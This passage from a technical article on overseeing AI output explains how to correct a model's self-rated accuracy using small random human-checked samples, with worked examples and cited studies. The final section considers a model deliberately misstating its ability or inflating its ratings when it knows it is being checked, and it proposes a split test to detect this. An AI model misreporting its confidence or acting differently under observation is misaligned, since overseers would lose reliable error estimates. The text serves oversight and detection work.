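A company can also defer by subject, for example by sending every tax question to a person. People then get many questions the model would have answered correctly, but this is still the cheaper policy if the model's estimates can't identify any group of tax questions with a success rate above the cut-off.

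Suppose the support team gets 100 tax tickets and 100 billing tickets, and the model's estimates split each subject's tickets into a higher-rated half and a lower-rated half. The costs are the same as before.

| | Tax | Billing |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the higher-rated half | 50% | 70% |
| Success rate in the lower-rated half | 20% | 40% |
| AUROC within the subject | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Cost of reviewing nothing | 6,500 | 4,500 |
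| Cost of reviewing the lower-rated half | 4,500 | 3,500 |
| Cost of reviewing everything | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The estimates rank tickets about equally well in both subjects. In billing, the team can use them to pick out 50 tickets that are safe enough to leave unreviewed, so deciding ticket by ticket is the cheapest policy. In tax, even the higher-rated half is below the 60% cut-off, so the team should review every ticket.

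The cost of an error can also justify one rule for a whole subject, such as handing over every tax ticket. If a wrong tax answer cost 1,000 instead of 100, the cut-off would rise to 96%, and the estimates would have to distinguish tickets with a 97% chance of success from those with a 90% chance. Few of the estimates in these experiments are good enough to do that.

The success rates behind such a rule should come from graded work, because models' own domain profiles were often wrong about which subjects were weak. A single correction for the model's average bias isn't enough either. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy from its choices. The estimates averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but they ranged from 38 points too low on loan applications to 27 points too high on toxic comments. With the 60% cut-off, a model could hand off loan cases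 it would have got right and keep toxic-comment cases it gets wrong.

The best share of judgments to hand off can differ between types of error as well as between subjects. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), models looking for false statements handed their least confident judgments to other models. For three types of false statement, accuracy was highest when the first model handed off 20% to 30% of its judgments. For another type, handing off any judgments made the results worse.

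People can write their own rules for when to trust a model. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2022), they did this for a model that moderated online comments, and the paper reports promising improvements in the model's performance. The rules save people from judging every comment, but people may misunderstand where the model is weak. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) cites an earlier experiment in which only half the participants accurately described where an AI system did much better or worse than humans. The 2023 paper therefore uses an algorithm to find these areas and describe them in plain language.

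## Checking a self-forecast against a small labelled sample

Sensible rules for delegating work to a model depend on success rates from graded tasks, but people can seldom grade more than a small part of its output. Suppose a model completes 10,000 tasks and rates its chance of success at 90% on 6,000 of them and 65% on the other 4,000. It has forecast an overall accuracy of 80%, or 2,000 errors. People then check 200 tasks chosen at random and find that 130, or 65%, are correct.

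The overseer could ignore the ratings and report 65%. But the model has also rated the 9,800 tasks that nobody checked, and those ratings may contain some information.

### Correcting the forecast

Prediction-powered inference combines a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists, who might have a handful of laboratory results and a machine's predictions for everything else. For a simple average, it is the same as a method that survey statisticians have long used. The overseer averages the model's estimates over all the tasks, then adds the average error of those estimates on the checked sample:

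corrected accuracy = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ)

Here f is the model's estimate for a task, and y is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The first sum covers all N = 10,000 tasks, and the second covers the n = 200 that people checked.

| Model's rating | All tasks | Checked tasks | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6,000 | 128 | 97 (76%) |
| 65% | 4,000 | 72 | 33 (46%) |
| Total | 10,000 (average rating 80%) | 200 (average rating 81%) | 130 (65%) |

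The corrected accuracy is 80% + (65% − 81%) = 64%. This is one percentage point below the sample's 65% because the sample happened to include slightly too many highly rated tasks.

Over many random samples, the average rating in the sample would equal the average rating of all the tasks, so the ratings would cancel out of the formula and leave the true accuracy. The corrected estimate is therefore right on average even if the ratings are terrible, as long as the sample is random.

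The 95% interval is

corrected accuracy ± 1.96 × √(variance of (y − f)/n + variance of f/N)

The first variance is about 0.207 and the second 0.015, so the interval is 6.3 points either way. (The original formula averages over a separate set of unchecked tasks, but including the 200 makes little difference here.)

| Basis of the estimate | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's ratings, treated as outcomes | 80% | 79.8% to 80.2% |
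| The 200 checked tasks alone | 65% | 58.4% to 71.6% |
| Ratings corrected by the sample | 64% | 57.7% to 70.3% |

The overseer should plan for about 3,600 errors, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 3,000 to 4,200.

The first interval in the table is very narrow but wrong, because averaging doesn't remove a shared bias. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found the same problem when comparing translation systems. Intervals calculated only from a language model's scores were supposed to contain the true difference between two systems 95% of the time, but did so only about 30% of the time. When the researchers corrected the scores with a small human sample, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from the human sample alone.

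The method treats the human checkers' verdicts as correct. If the checkers marked 5% of the correct answers as wrong, the corrected accuracy would be about 3 points too low, and more ratings from the model wouldn't fix that.

### What the ratings contribute

Adding 10,000 ratings narrowed the interval only slightly, from ±6.6 points to ±6.3. If the model had been equally accurate on both groups of tasks, the ratings would have added noise without information and widened the interval to ±6.8 points.

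To prevent this, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the ratings an adjustable weight λ:

corrected accuracy = sample accuracy + λ × (average rating of all tasks − average rating of checked tasks)

best λ = covariance of y and f ÷ ((1 + n/N) × variance of f)

A weight of 0 ignores the ratings and a weight of 1 gives the original method. Here the best weight is about 1.1, because the two ratings are 25 points apart and the measured accuracies are 30 points apart. With that weight, the estimate becomes 63.9% and the interval hardly changes.

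With the best weight, the variance of the estimate depends on the correlation ρ between the ratings and the outcomes:

variance = (variance of y ÷ n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

When there are far more tasks than checks, the last fraction is close to 1, and using the ratings reduces the number of checks needed for a given precision by a proportion of about ρ². *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) recommends this rule of thumb for planning studies. The correlation here is 0.3, so the ratings save about 9% of the checks. Checking 182 tasks and using the ratings gives about the same precision as checking 200 without them.

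A constant forecast does not reduce the number of tasks the overseer has to check. If the model had rated every task at 80%, the corrected accuracy would be 80% + (65% − 80%) = 65%, with the same interval as the sample alone. Even if the constant were exactly right, the overseer would still need the sample to confirm it. In the support team's example, Forecaster A's perfect total would not have reduced the number of checks. Forecaster B's total was far too high, but its ranking was perfect, so a small sample would have been enough to estimate the total very accurately.

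The level of the ratings doesn't matter here either, because the sample corrects it. If the model lowered all its ratings by 30 points, the corrected accuracy would be 50% + (65% − 51%), still 64%. The ratings are therefore useful only for how well they separate successes from failures. The next table converts AUROC into savings, assuming that the ratings of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width and that 65% of the tasks succeed.

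| AUROC | Correlation | Checks saved | Checks needed to match 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 200 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 3% | 194 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 11% | 178 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 24% | 151 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 43% | 114 |

The coding agents' estimates before and after hard software repairs had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.64, so using them would save at most about 5% of the checks. Asking another model to judge the answers may not save much more. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. It agreed with people 68% of the time, but its judgments had a correlation of only 0.18 with theirs, which would save about 3% of the checks.

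In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a model judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reductions they measured in practice were even smaller.

A model's confidence ratings can help even if it is more confident when it is wrong, because their weight can be negative. Such ratings narrow the interval as much as ratings with an equally strong correlation in the right direction.

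The overseer has to estimate the weight from the same small sample, which adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, weighted ratings improve on the labels alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2). With 200 checks this threshold is 0.07, so a correlation of 0.3 is well above it, and estimating the weight reduces the saving only from 9% to 8.5%. With ten checks the threshold is 0.35, so using the same ratings would make the estimate worse.

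The usual calculation always gives a narrower interval than the labels alone, even when the estimate is less accurate. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the sample in half, choosing the weight on each half and applying it to the other, then averaging the two results. This raises the required correlation for 200 checks to 0.10.

Better ratings would further reduce the number of checks needed. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, used graded answers to train a simple predictor of whether a new answer is correct. It combines existing confidence scores with the model's record on similar questions, and it consistently did better than the scores alone. An overseer with graded work from earlier months could train such a predictor and use its estimates in place of the model's own. The 200 new checks should not be used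 for training, because the basic method assumes that the predictions don't depend on the sample used to correct them.

### Estimating accuracy with no new labels

When nobody can check any of the new tasks in time, the simplest option is to average the model's stated confidence, but this can be badly wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models. Several had reasonable accuracy but worse Brier scores than a baseline of calibrated random guessing, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

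Average thresholded confidence, a method Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, doesn't need calibrated probabilities. In their tests it was two to four times more accurate than earlier methods. But the confidence cut-off chosen on old graded tasks also has to work on the new ones, and for language models it may not. Ministral 8B's cut-off from trivia questions, for example, failed on questions about cities.

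Newer methods try to calibrate a language model's confidence without graded answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses the confidence of the pre-trained model underlying the chat model. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) samples a second answer to a question, checks whether it matches the first, and uses such matches to train an estimate of how consistent the model is. Across 36 combinations of models and datasets, these estimates tracked how often the answers were correct.

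Agreement is a good substitute for accuracy only when consistent answers tend to be right. If a model keeps repeating the same mistake, this method would make it more confident in that mistake.

Every label-free method can miss some changes in error rate. If a company changes its refund policy, the customers' messages, the model's answers and its confidence may all stay the same while many of the answers become wrong. No calculation from these alone could detect the change.

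Accuracy can be impossible to determine even when the messages do change. Suppose a model decides whether customers are due a refund by saying yes to long messages and no to short ones. Of last month's 1,000 messages, 500 came from customers who were due a refund, and 450 of those were long. Of the 500 from customers who weren't, 200 were long and 300 were short. The model was right on 450 + 300 = 750 messages. This month, 800 of the 1,000 messages are long. The table shows two possible reasons for the increase.

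| What changed | Correct on long messages | Correct on short messages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers write longer messages, but a message of a given length is as likely as before to deserve a refund | 554 of 800 | 171 of 200 | 73% |
| More customers are due a refund, but each kind of customer writes as before | 720 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 84% |

The overseer has the same old grades and sees the same new messages in both cases, so any label-free method must give the same forecast for both, and that forecast will be wrong in at least one. Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, accuracy on new tasks can be determined from old graded tasks and new ungraded ones only if some assumption about the change also fixes how likely each possible answer is to be correct for each new task. Without such an assumption, estimating a model's accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible answers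 to the new tasks.

Checking even a few of the new tasks removes the need for this assumption. If the overseer checked 50 randomly chosen messages, the interval would be roughly 10 to 12 points either way, which would give some evidence about which explanation was right. The label-free scores could still be used in place of the model's ratings in prediction-powered inference.

### Deciding where to check

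If the 10,000 tasks cover 20 subjects equally, a random sample of 200 includes only about ten from each. At 65% accuracy, the standard error for one subject is 15 points, so the sample could easily miss a weak subject. A model's warning that it is bad at tax questions could help the overseer decide where to look first, even before any tasks have been checked. Models have been poor enough at predicting their accuracy by subject that the overseer should check more tax tasks before acting on the warning. Another 50 random tax tasks would measure accuracy on tax to within about 13 points. Subjects the model rates as strong need some checks too.

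The ratings can also help the overseer choose which tasks to check when estimating the overall error rate. The simplest way is to check the same share of each group, here 120 of the tasks rated 90% and 80 of those rated 65%. The overseer then weights each group's accuracy by its share of all the tasks. The sample can no longer contain too many highly rated tasks, so this method gives most of the benefit of the correction.

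Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested sampling by group on language-model answers that people had already judged, using automatic scores to form the groups. For judgments of which answer people preferred, sampling without groups had 7% to 62% more squared error than sampling the same share of each of ten groups. With these groups, even the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

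Checking some groups more heavily can reduce the error further, but it is riskier. A group in which almost everything succeeds, or almost everything fails, needs few checks because its tasks are so alike. For a fixed number of checks, the best number in each group is proportional to

group size × standard deviation of the outcomes in the group

The overseer doesn't know those standard deviations and has to guess them from the scores. When Liu and colleagues did this for 19 question-answering systems, the squared error ranged from 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher than with equal shares. In the worst case, the automatic scores for one group were almost perfect, so the rule cut that group's checks from 25 to five, but people had accepted only 77% of its answers.

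In the 10,000-task case, an overseer who believed the model's ratings would check 97 of the tasks rated 90% and 103 of those rated 65%, which would give about 2% more variance than equal shares. An overseer who knew in advance the accuracies found in the sample would check 113 and 87, which would reduce the variance by only 0.6% compared with equal shares. Equal shares are the better choice unless there is good evidence that the ratings can be trusted.

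Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, reduce the risk by learning from the checks as they arrive. A model labels texts, for example as polite or impolite, and states its confidence in each label. The researchers use the human labels collected so far to predict the model's errors from its confidence, and then choose texts with larger predicted errors more often. Each text i has a known probability πᵢ of being checked, and the estimate of an average is

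(1/N) Σ [λfᵢ + (yᵢ − λfᵢ) × cᵢ/πᵢ]

where cᵢ is 1 if a person checked the text and 0 otherwise. A text with a 1% chance of a check counts 100 times when a person does check it, so oversampling the doubtful texts doesn't bias the result. The method needed over 25% fewer human labels in tests on politeness, stance and political bias. The stated confidence was informative in all three settings, which an overseer can't take for granted.

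Standard confidence intervals may not be valid when earlier results influence which tasks people check next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods for evaluating AI assume there is no such influence, although some newer ones allow for it. When Liu and colleagues used a first round of labels to decide where to collect the rest, standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 88% to 94% of the time.

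Checking tasks to measure the error rate is also different from checking them to repair errors. Someone who wants to fix as many errors as possible should start with the tasks rated 65%, of which 54% were wrong in the sample. But an overseer who checked only those tasks would put the model's accuracy at 46% and miss the errors among the tasks rated 90%. Based on the sample, that group contains about 1,450 errors, or 40% of the total. A team that wants to do both should keep a random sample separate from its repair queue.

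### Testing whether a forecast is honest

The random sample also tests the self-forecast. The model's ratings for the 200 checked tasks were 16 points too high, with a standard error of about 3.2 points, so chance can't explain the gap. But the gap doesn't show that the model was dishonest, because models' bias toward flattering answers about themselves could also produce it.

A more specific test is whether the ratings change when the model is told that people will check its answers. The overseer could split the tasks at random into two halves before the model rates them, and tell it for only one half that people will check every answer. With 5,000 tasks in each half, the difference between the average ratings would have a standard error of only about a quarter of a point, so even a one-point effect would be detectable without any grading. The model might just become more cautious when someone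 mentions a check, so the overseer would still need graded tasks from both halves to see which ratings were more accurate.

The checked sample must be random and outside the model's control because a model could misstate its ability on purpose. With such a sample, if a model rated every task at 95%, the ratings would cancel out of the formula, and the overseer would be left with the estimate from the sample alone, which is 65%, give or take 6.6 points.
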